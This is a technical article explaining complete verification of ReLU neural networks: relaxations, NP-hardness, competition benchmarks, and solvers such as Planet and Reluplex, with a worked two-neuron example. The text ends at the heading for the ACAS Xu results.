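# Complete verification of neural networks with SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound

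## The question a complete verifier answers

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically. A complete verifier takes a trained network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Given enough time and memory, it either proves that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set or returns an input from the set whose output does not.

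Proofs about programs go back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right value. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from that proof and explains why it has no direct counterpart for neural networks. Unlike a factorial, "a picture of a cat" has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. One can only specify narrower properties. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses handwritten digits as an example. No formula separates every 2 from every 7, but one can require the network to classify all images close to a given 7 as a 7.

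Control systems allow more specific properties. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each (the neuron type defined below) compute steering advice. The networks score each possible manoeuvre, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. One property is that when an intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast, the score for "carry on as before" must stay below 1,500. Someone who knows aircraft had to think of that property, because a verifier only checks the properties it is given. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that specification is harder than verification.

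### Networks, inputs and conditions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. Most verification work concerns the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols, with x as the input and a(0) = x, layer i computes

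z(i) = W(i) a(i−1) + b(i),  a(i) = ReLU(z(i)),

where the matrix W(i) holds the weights and the vector b(i) the constants. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its sums are the output f(x). This covers more than it may seem to. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, is a linear layer whose weights repeat, and the maximum of two numbers p and q equals ReLU(p − q) + q.

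A property then says that inputs from a set X lead to outputs in a set Y:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) takes X to be a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, and Y to be a polytope or the complement of one. Solvers usually work with the negation and search for a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output lies outside Y. A verification query is the yes-or-no question of whether a counterexample exists.

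Because the query negates the property, the answers of logic-based solvers confuse newcomers. These solvers report "sat" (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample and "unsat" when none exists, so "unsat" means the property holds. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, write the query as a triple of network, input domain and unsafe output domain, and point out that one can rewrite any common query so that the network has a single output and the unsafe outputs are the positive numbers. A verifier that handles this form therefore handles nearly all the queries people ask.

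The standard example is local robustness. Take a classifier with one output per class, which predicts the class with the largest output, and an input x0 that it assigns to class c. The classifier is locally robust at x0 if no input within a distance ε changes the prediction:

for every x with |x_k − x0_k| ≤ ε in each coordinate k, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, which is a box. Other distances are possible, but the box is convenient because linear inequalities describe it. For a greyscale image of a digit from the MNIST dataset, with 28 × 28 pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white), ε = 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels change independently by up to a tenth of the full range. A counterexample is an image in that box for which some other class scores at least as high as c. The property is called "local" because a proof covers only the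 neighbourhood of one image.

### Sound, complete, incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always answers "unknown" meets it. A verifier is complete if it also reaches a verdict, "holds" or "violated", on every query, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown", because it analyses an over-approximation of the network, which is a set of behaviours that includes all the network's real ones and some it never shows.

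Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues put the requirement that a reported violation be real under completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) puts it under soundness. The difference matters little, because a claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. A claimed proof is harder to check, which is why soundness usually means that a "holds" answer is reliable.

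### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and the network computes

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,
a1 = ReLU(z1),  a2 = ReLU(z2),
y = a1 + a2.

The property is y ≤ 2.5. The first layer comes from an example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019). The network in that example has another layer.

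Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. A choice of on or off for every neuron is an activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains and the output is a linear function of the input. Two neurons have four patterns, and here each one occupies a triangular quarter of the input square:

| a1 | a2 | Where in the square | y equals | Largest y |
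|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, which is below the property's bound, so the property holds. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, because its output is 2.

Testing cannot prove the true property y ≤ 2.5, because any finite number of passed tests is compatible with a violation somewhere between the tested points. Testing can also fail to show that a property is false. The inputs that violate y ≤ 1.99 make up only about 0.25% of the square, nearly all of them in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, so a hundred random test inputs would miss them all with a probability of about 78%. More tests would make a miss less likely. In higher dimensions, even the corners are too many to test.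 The box around an MNIST image has 2^784 corners, about 10^236, and testing them all could still miss a violation elsewhere in the box.

Unlike random sampling, attack algorithms follow the network's gradient towards a wrong output, and they find many counterexamples quickly. But an attack that finds nothing gives no mathematical guarantee that the region is safe, as Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. Testing and attacks can therefore show that a property is "violated" but not that it "holds".

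### Bounds that are true but too loose

Proving that y stays below 2.5 requires an upper bound on y that holds over the whole square. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the computation with a range. Since x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns that range into [0, 2], and the sum of two such ranges is [0, 4]. So y ≤ 4, which is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5. The bound is loose because a1 can reach 2 only when x2 is 1 and a2 only when x2 is −1, but interval arithmetic lets x2 take a different value in each neuron.

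The ranges are still useful. The numbers −2 and 2 are pre-activation bounds, meaning a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's value z before its activation function. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the cases for a ReLU. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off for every input in the set and outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it is on for every input in the set and outputs z. In both cases, the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the bounds don't determine whether it is on or off. Both neurons in the example are unstable. Looser bounds can make a neuron count as unstable even if it never switches, so the number of unstable neurons depends partly on how much work went into computing the bounds.

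For an unstable neuron, Ehlers replaced the bent line of the ReLU by a triangle around it, which three linear inequalities describe:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and the ReLU never rises above it. This is the triangle relaxation. Every constraint on the network is now linear, so finding the largest y is a linear program (LP), which standard software solves efficiently even with many thousands of variables.

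With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This bound of 3 improves on 4 because x2 now cancels as it should. It would prove y ≤ 3.2, but not y ≤ 2.5. The linear program reaches 3 at, for example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it allows a1 = a2 = 1.5. The real network has a1 = a2 = 1 there and outputs 2. Such a point is called a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network. An incomplete verifier that stops here has neither a proof nor a real counterexample, so it must return "unknown" even though the property is true.

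The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains its graph, so a better line over the ReLU would not help. Salman and colleagues proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter, and this limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that treating each neuron separately keeps the triangle small and simple, which makes it attractive, but also limits the bounds it gives.

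Singh and colleagues got past the barrier by relaxing several neurons together. For the two neurons of the example their method adds the inequality

2·a1 + 2·a2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2.

It holds because 2·ReLU(z) − z is the absolute value of z, and |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| never exceeds 2 on the square. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, it follows that y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves the property. The exact joint relaxation of k neurons requires the convex hull of 2^k pieces, and computing each hull can itself take time exponential in k, so Singh and colleagues computed it directly only for groups of two or three and approximated it for larger ones. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, groups of three shrank the volume of the box around the possible outputs by nine orders of magnitude compared with the triangle. The method remains incomplete because a tighter relaxation still contains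 behaviours that the network does not have.

### Checking every pattern

The table of patterns above is enough to build a complete method for ReLU networks. Once the verifier fixes every unstable neuron on or off, a single linear program can determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists, as Ehlers describes. An "on" neuron contributes the constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z, and an "off" neuron contributes z ≤ 0 and a = 0. These constraints are exact rather than relaxed, so a solution is a real input with its real output. If the constraints contradict one another, no input produces that pattern and the verifier moves on to the next one.

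The example requires four linear programs, whose maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Every input belongs to at least one pattern and all four maxima are below 2.5, so the property holds. If one of the maxima had exceeded 2.5, the input that attained it would have been a counterexample. The procedure is sound and complete, and it always ends with a verdict.

Solving a separate linear program for every activation pattern is also impractical for all but very small networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that U unstable neurons, with up to K linear pieces in each activation function, can produce K^U patterns, all of which such a method must handle in the worst case. For ReLUs, where K is 2, ten unstable neurons give 1,024 linear programs, which a laptop can manage, but a thousand give about 10^301. A machine solving a billion linear programs every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than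 10^27.

Katz and colleagues reported that general solvers which enumerate the cases run into the explosion in the number of cases in practice, and can handle only very small networks. A fast algorithm for all queries is unlikely, since the problem is NP-complete. But in their experiments with ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

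## Why the problem is hard, in theory and in practice

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the certificate's size and the checking time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

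Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but their proofs of membership in NP and of NP-hardness both had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for very simple networks.

### A certificate for "violated"

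Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange objected that inputs are real numbers, and that Katz and colleagues never showed that at least one counterexample has a reasonable number of digits. Without such a bound, the certificate might not be short.

Their own certificate is an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU. Checking it means solving one linear program, as in the pattern-by-pattern method of the previous section. That program has a solution exactly when some counterexample has the pattern, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

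The same argument shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If a network has at most k ReLUs, for some fixed k, a verifier can try all 2^k patterns in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. An expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the membership proof to every piecewise linear activation function and supplies the bound on digits that Katz and colleagues left out.

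The certificate only works in one direction. To show that a property holds, a verifier has to exclude every pattern, and nobody knows a certificate for this that is always short. (Counting the counterexamples, or verifying some quantized networks, is believed to be harder still.)

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The other half of the proof is to rewrite a problem already known to be NP-hard, usually 3-SAT, as a verification query. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as (x1 or not x2 or x3), each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

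Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not x2" becomes 1 − x2. The clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

If at least one of the three parts is true, they add up to 1 or more, so the ReLU returns 0 and the expression equals 1. The clause is false only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, in which case the ReLU returns 1 and the expression equals 0.

This would finish the proof if inputs could only be 0 or 1, but a network accepts everything in between. Set every variable to 1/2. Each part of each clause is then 1/2, the three parts add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs a second component that detects fractional inputs:

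x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x up to x = 1/2 and 1 − x from there on. On [0, 1] it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues went wrong here. Its component for the same job was supposed to stay within a small tolerance only near 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the component stays within the tolerance on the whole interval, so it accepts the all-1/2 input. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange's replacement is the function above with its sign reversed.

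For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the two components combine into a single output:

y = Σ (over clauses) ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three parts) + Σ (over variables) [x_i − ReLU(2·x_i − 1)].

No term is negative when the inputs lie in [0, 1], so y is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "y > 0 for all inputs in the box" is violated exactly when the formula has a solution, and any counterexample is a solution. Writing down the network takes a few steps per clause. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so verification is NP-hard.

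The network needs only one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and one output, because x_i equals ReLU(x_i) on [0, 1]. Sälzer and Lange's proof uses a network of the same dimensions. A formula with 30 variables and 120 clauses becomes a network of 180 ReLUs, fewer than the 300 in a single ACAS Xu network. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange proved that it also stays NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input, or if all weights and constants come from a set of three numbers, one positive, one negative and zero. They conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically useful class of networks with a fast verification algorithm.

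### The same reduction as a test for verifiers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this kind of reduction to build SAT ReLU, a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark. Manino generated 100 random formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Each has 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable, and becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the formula and one that rejects fractional inputs. Because the right verdict is known beforehand, the benchmark exposes verifiers that give wrong answers.

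Four of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 instances, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Two others, NNV and n2v, found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsolvable. PyRAT found all 50 solutions and 39 of the 50 proofs. This is roughly what one would expect, since a solution is a short certificate that the property is violated, and there may be no short certificate that a property holds.

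This is consistent with the theory. Modern SAT solvers easily solve random formulas with 100 variables, but NP-hardness concerns how solving time grows on the worst formulas of each size.

### Why the worst case is a poor guide

NP-hardness means that some queries are presumably too hard for any algorithm to answer in a reasonable time, but such queries may never arise for networks trained on images or flight data. Albarghouthi noted in 2021 that constraint-based verifiers had handled networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs, even though a few hundred can encode a difficult formula.

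The competition gives a rough idea of how many queries are easy. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then tries bound propagation (computing output bounds by passing linear inequalities through the layers), and stops if neither settles the query. It never splits a query in two, for example by fixing a neuron on in one half and off in the other. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, so more elaborate methods matter mostly for proofs. The share of easy queries in ordinary use is probably higher, because the designers of several benchmarks removed instances that bound propagation alone could prove.

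The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of unstable neurons, those that need a case split, than on the total number of ReLUs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao and colleagues give the example that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need a case split, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need one. A comparison in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which studies properties that relate several runs of a network to each other, supports this. The tested networks for CIFAR (small colour photographs), handwritten digits and traffic signs had similar depth and layers, but the CIFAR network had far more unstable neurons, and the paper attributes its splitting method's weak results on CIFAR to them.

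A larger ε makes more neurons unstable. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, z1 and z2 both lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε for inputs in a box of radius ε around the point (1, 0). Up to ε = 1/2, both neurons are always on and the network is linear on the box. Beyond that, both are unstable.

But the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of unstable neurons. If the box is centered at (0, 0) instead, both neurons are unstable for every ε. The question is again whether y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2ε, while the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3ε and interval arithmetic gives 4ε.

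| ε | What settles the query |
|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | interval arithmetic |
| 0.625 to 0.833 | the triangle relaxation |
| 0.833 to 1.25 | splitting, or relaxing both neurons together |
| above 1.25 | a counterexample such as (ε, 0) |

How hard a query is to verify depends on the margin, the distance between the true maximum and the limit of 2.5. If the property holds by a wide margin, a crude bound is enough to prove it. If it clearly fails, an attack easily finds a counterexample. The hard queries are those where the property barely holds or fails only in a tiny region. Increasing ε can therefore make an easy query hard and then easy again.

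Which values of ε are difficult also depends on the method. On CIFAR, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* compares methods that split neurons individually with one that splits on relations between runs. At ε = 1/256, the individual methods solved 16 instances each and the relational method solved 5. At 2/256 they solved about the same number, and at 3/256 the relational method solved more.

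For image classifiers trained to be verifiable, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each of six networks and stopped every run after 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
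| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger ε has far fewer timeouts, but each network was trained for its own ε. Training for 8/255 has to make the network much less sensitive to input changes, which would make it easier to verify, and it lowers standard accuracy by about 26 points. Because ε and training change together, the table doesn't show that a larger ε makes a given network easier to verify.

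At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) is 5.76 points lower than the normal network's, but its timeout rate is 7.75 points higher. Timeouts could account for the whole difference, so the wide network might be just as robust.

### Training networks to be verifiable

One way to reduce the difficulty caused by unstable neurons is to train networks that have fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues introduced this idea as ReLU stability. Determining exactly whether a neuron is stable is itself hard, so the method estimates pre-activation bounds and penalises neurons that are unstable under those estimates. The network learns to keep its neurons away from the switching point while it learns its task.

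The people who train a network now also try to make it easier to verify. Albarghouthi lists easier-to-verify networks as one of two ways to scale verification, along with better solvers. Some later training methods push neurons to behave consistently across a neighbourhood, which also tightens their bounds, while certified training optimises the bounds on the output directly. Solvers also use stability during a search. Fixing one neuron can narrow the bounds of others until they become stable, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a verifier that detects this does not need to split on those neurons.

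### Adding instability on purpose

A network trained for stability also differs from an ordinary one in other ways, such as accuracy and margins, so a faster proof doesn't show that stability was the reason. Li and Nguyen (2025) came closer to a controlled experiment in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes.

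Take a neuron whose value z before the ReLU lies between l and u, and pick a number τ between these bounds. ReluSplitter replaces the neuron by two new ones and a third that combines them:

p = ReLU(z − τ),  q = ReLU(τ − z),  output = ReLU(p − q + τ).

Since p − q always equals z − τ, the output is still ReLU(z). But z − τ can be positive or negative, so p and q are both unstable. In Li and Nguyen's example, z ranges from 3 to 7, so the original neuron is always on. With τ = 4.5, the small network around it goes from two unstable neurons to four, and from 4 possible patterns to 16.

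Many of those patterns can't occur, because p and q are never on together. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately doesn't enforce this constraint. At z = 4.5 the original neuron outputs 4.5, but with a triangle relaxation for p and another for q, the relaxed output can be anything from about 3.56 to 5.44. The replacement therefore adds cases and loosens the bounds.

Li and Nguyen tested four leading verifiers on altered versions of competition benchmarks. On MNIST_FC, a set of fully connected digit classifiers, the average slowdown was more than fivefold. On Oval21 (convolutional networks) and SRI_ResNet (residual networks), some instances that had been solved in less than 120 seconds before the alteration were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

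The replacement leaves the function, the input set, the margin and the correct verdict unchanged, so the slowdown must come from how the network is written down. This is good evidence that instability itself makes verification slow, although some of the slowdown may come from the extra neurons and layer that the replacement adds.

Verifiers have since improved on such instances. The 2025 competition already included a ReluSplitter benchmark (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the benchmark had 120 instances, some original and some altered, and the altered ones had three times the usual time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while SuperSimple, which cannot split, solved 52.

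ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty, and the verdict for the altered query is known only if the original's is. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (ICML 2026) instead constructs queries whose answers follow mathematically from how they are built, so researchers can study where verifiers fail and catch those that give wrong answers.

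## Logic-based solvers from NeVer to Reluplex and Marabou

Early work on exact verification started from general-purpose logic solvers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula made of statements about numbers, such as "x1 + x2 ≤ 3 or x1 ≥ 5", and looks for values of the variables that make it true. Within the SMT solver, a SAT solver selects which statements should hold, and a theory solver checks whether any values satisfy all of them at once. If none do, the SAT solver tries a different selection. This architecture is called DPLL(T), where T stands for "theory".

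A verification query fits the format well because the input ranges, the weighted sums and the negated property are all linear statements, and only the activation functions are difficult to handle.

### NeVer and the sigmoid networks

A common activation function in 2010 was the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that rises from 0 to 1. Arithmetic with such functions is undecidable, so no solver can handle all of it exactly. That year, Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* presented NeVer, a tool that covers the curve with a staircase of boxes. Each box is p wide and p/4 high, which is high enough because the curve's slope never exceeds 1/4. Replacing the curve with boxes turns the network into a formula of linear constraints, which the solver HySAT searches for a violation.

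If HySAT finds no counterexample, the real network has none either, because the boxes contain the curve. If HySAT does find one, NeVer runs the real network on that input. The search ends if the real network also violates the limit. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer shrinks p and starts again. This makes the boxes smaller everywhere, not just around the spurious counterexample. The loop can run forever if the network's true maximum exactly equals the limit, because the boxes then always extend above the limit and every counterexample is spurious.

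Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network with six inputs and three hidden neurons that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from the arm's joint angles. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer proved in about six seconds that the predictions stay within 0.575 metres, and it found a real counterexample to a limit of 0.55 metres. When they added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network, the provable limit fell to 0.45 metres.

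However, HySAT took much longer at higher precision. On a network with three hidden neurons, it checked one easy limit in 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

The networks stayed small for several years. According to Katz and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work of 2012 handled at most 20 hidden neurons. Scheibler and colleagues (2015) extended the SMT solver iSAT3 to analyse a neural controller for a pendulum, and Ehlers reports that 26 nodes were already a challenge. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes NeVer's successor, NeVer2, which uses bound propagation and branches on unstable ReLU neurons.

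### Why general solvers stalled on ReLUs

SMT solvers scale poorly on ReLU networks, even though ReLUs need no boxes and the solvers are designed for linear arithmetic with case distinctions. The SAT solver treats each case as a true-or-false choice, with no information about how one neuron's state limits another's, so it faces the explosion of activation patterns described in the first section.

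To measure how poorly this works, Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and the optimisation software Gurobi eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of four hours. The task in each query was to determine whether one output can reach a certain value, and the correct answer was always yes.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
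| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' results on the lack of direct support for ReLUs and on exact arithmetic with fractions, which is much slower than the usual floating-point arithmetic. Judging from Gurobi's logs, the ReLUs seem to matter more. Gurobi was fast whenever it could answer without splitting into cases, but it ran out of time whenever it had to split.

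Huang and colleagues (2017) avoided the cases. Their method replaces the region around an input with a finite set of points, checks that the network gives all of them the same label, and repeats this layer by layer. The method works for any activation function. Katz and colleagues object that a "holds" verdict depends on the assumption that the chosen points represent the whole region.

Ehlers's tool Planet combines a SAT solver, which sets each neuron to on or off, with the triangle relaxation of the whole network. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the relaxation still has a solution under the choices made so far. If it has none, Planet discards every on/off pattern that extends those choices, without having to decide the remaining neurons.

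Ehlers first tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, with 40 linear neurons, a layer that takes maxima, and 21 ReLUs. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the 500 queries. When Ehlers added the triangle constraints to their input, both improved, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Most of the gain therefore came from the relaxation rather than from Planet's specialised search.

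Planet also handled a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including 18 ReLUs and 48 nodes that each take the maximum of 16 values. Together these give 2^210 combinations of cases (Ehlers gives 2^162, apparently a slip). In under two minutes, Planet proved that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8%, while keeping those near the border fixed, cannot make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, Planet had not returned an answer after four hours.

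### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published the same year, changes the theory solver itself. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly and split them only when necessary.

The simplex method keeps a tableau, a list of equations that each express one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. It also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and each step moves one such variable back to its bound. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones from the equations. To change a basic variable, it first performs a pivot, rearranging an equation so that the variable swaps places with a non-basic one. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move in the direction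 that would bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, z before the activation and a after it. No equation connects the two, so for a while a can differ from ReLU(z). The search then goes like this:

1. Move any variable that is out of bounds back to its bound, as in ordinary simplex.
2. When all bounds hold, look for a broken pair, one where a is not ReLU(z). If there is none, report "sat" with the current input as the counterexample.
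3. Repair a broken pair by setting z to the value of a, or a to ReLU(z), after a pivot if the variable is basic. This may break other things, so return to the first step.
4. If the same pair needs repair again and again, split: try the neuron as off (z ≤ 0) and as on (z ≥ 0).

The two-neuron network from the first section shows what happens in practice. Its tableau is

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  y = a1 + a2,

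with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and neither a1 nor a2 below zero. (Katz and colleagues also give every equation an extra variable, which would only lengthen the run.) The query is y ≥ 2.5, and the search starts with every variable at zero. One possible run begins as follows.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | What is wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 2.5 |
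| 1. Raise y, with a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | a1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
| 2. Raise z1, with x1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1, a2 ≠ ReLU(z2) |
| 3. Lower x1, raising x2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x2 is above 1 |
| 4. Lower x2, with z1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | a1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
| 5. Lower a1, raising a2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | a2 ≠ ReLU(z2) |
| 6. Raise z2, lowering x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | a1 ≠ ReLU(z1) |
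| 7. Lower a1, raising a2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | a2 ≠ ReLU(z2) |

In step 1, for example, y is basic and too small. The solver rewrites the third equation as a1 = y − a2 and raises y to 2.5, which also raises a1.

From step 4 onwards the repairs achieve nothing. The values of z1 and z2 add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2, while a1 and a2 have to add up to 2.5. Each repair moves the missing 0.5 from one neuron to the other. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that five is a good limit, counting both the changes of value and the pivots that repair a pair, and the first neuron reaches five in step 7. So Reluplex splits on it:

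- If the neuron is off, a1 is 0 and a2 must be at least 2.5. The second neuron is then on, so z2 must also be at least 2.5, but x1 − x2 never exceeds 2.
- If the neuron is on, a1 equals z1 and is at most 2, so a2 must be at least 0.5. The second neuron is then on too, and y equals 2·x1, which never reaches 2.5.

Both halves are impossible. The answer is "unsat", and the property holds.

For the query y ≥ 2, the same first three steps would have ended at the input (1, 1), where the network does output 2, so Reluplex would have reported "sat" without splitting.

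Bound tightening rules out both halves of the split by deriving new bounds for a variable from the bounds of the others in its equation. It could have avoided the split here. Neither a1 nor a2 can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 for them to add up to 2.5. Both neurons must then be on, so y can't exceed 2. Interval arithmetic couldn't prove this in the first section because it only worked forwards from the inputs, whereas Reluplex also works backwards from the query.

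Bound tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile in Reluplex because, after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed all the others as active or inactive.

### The ACAS Xu results

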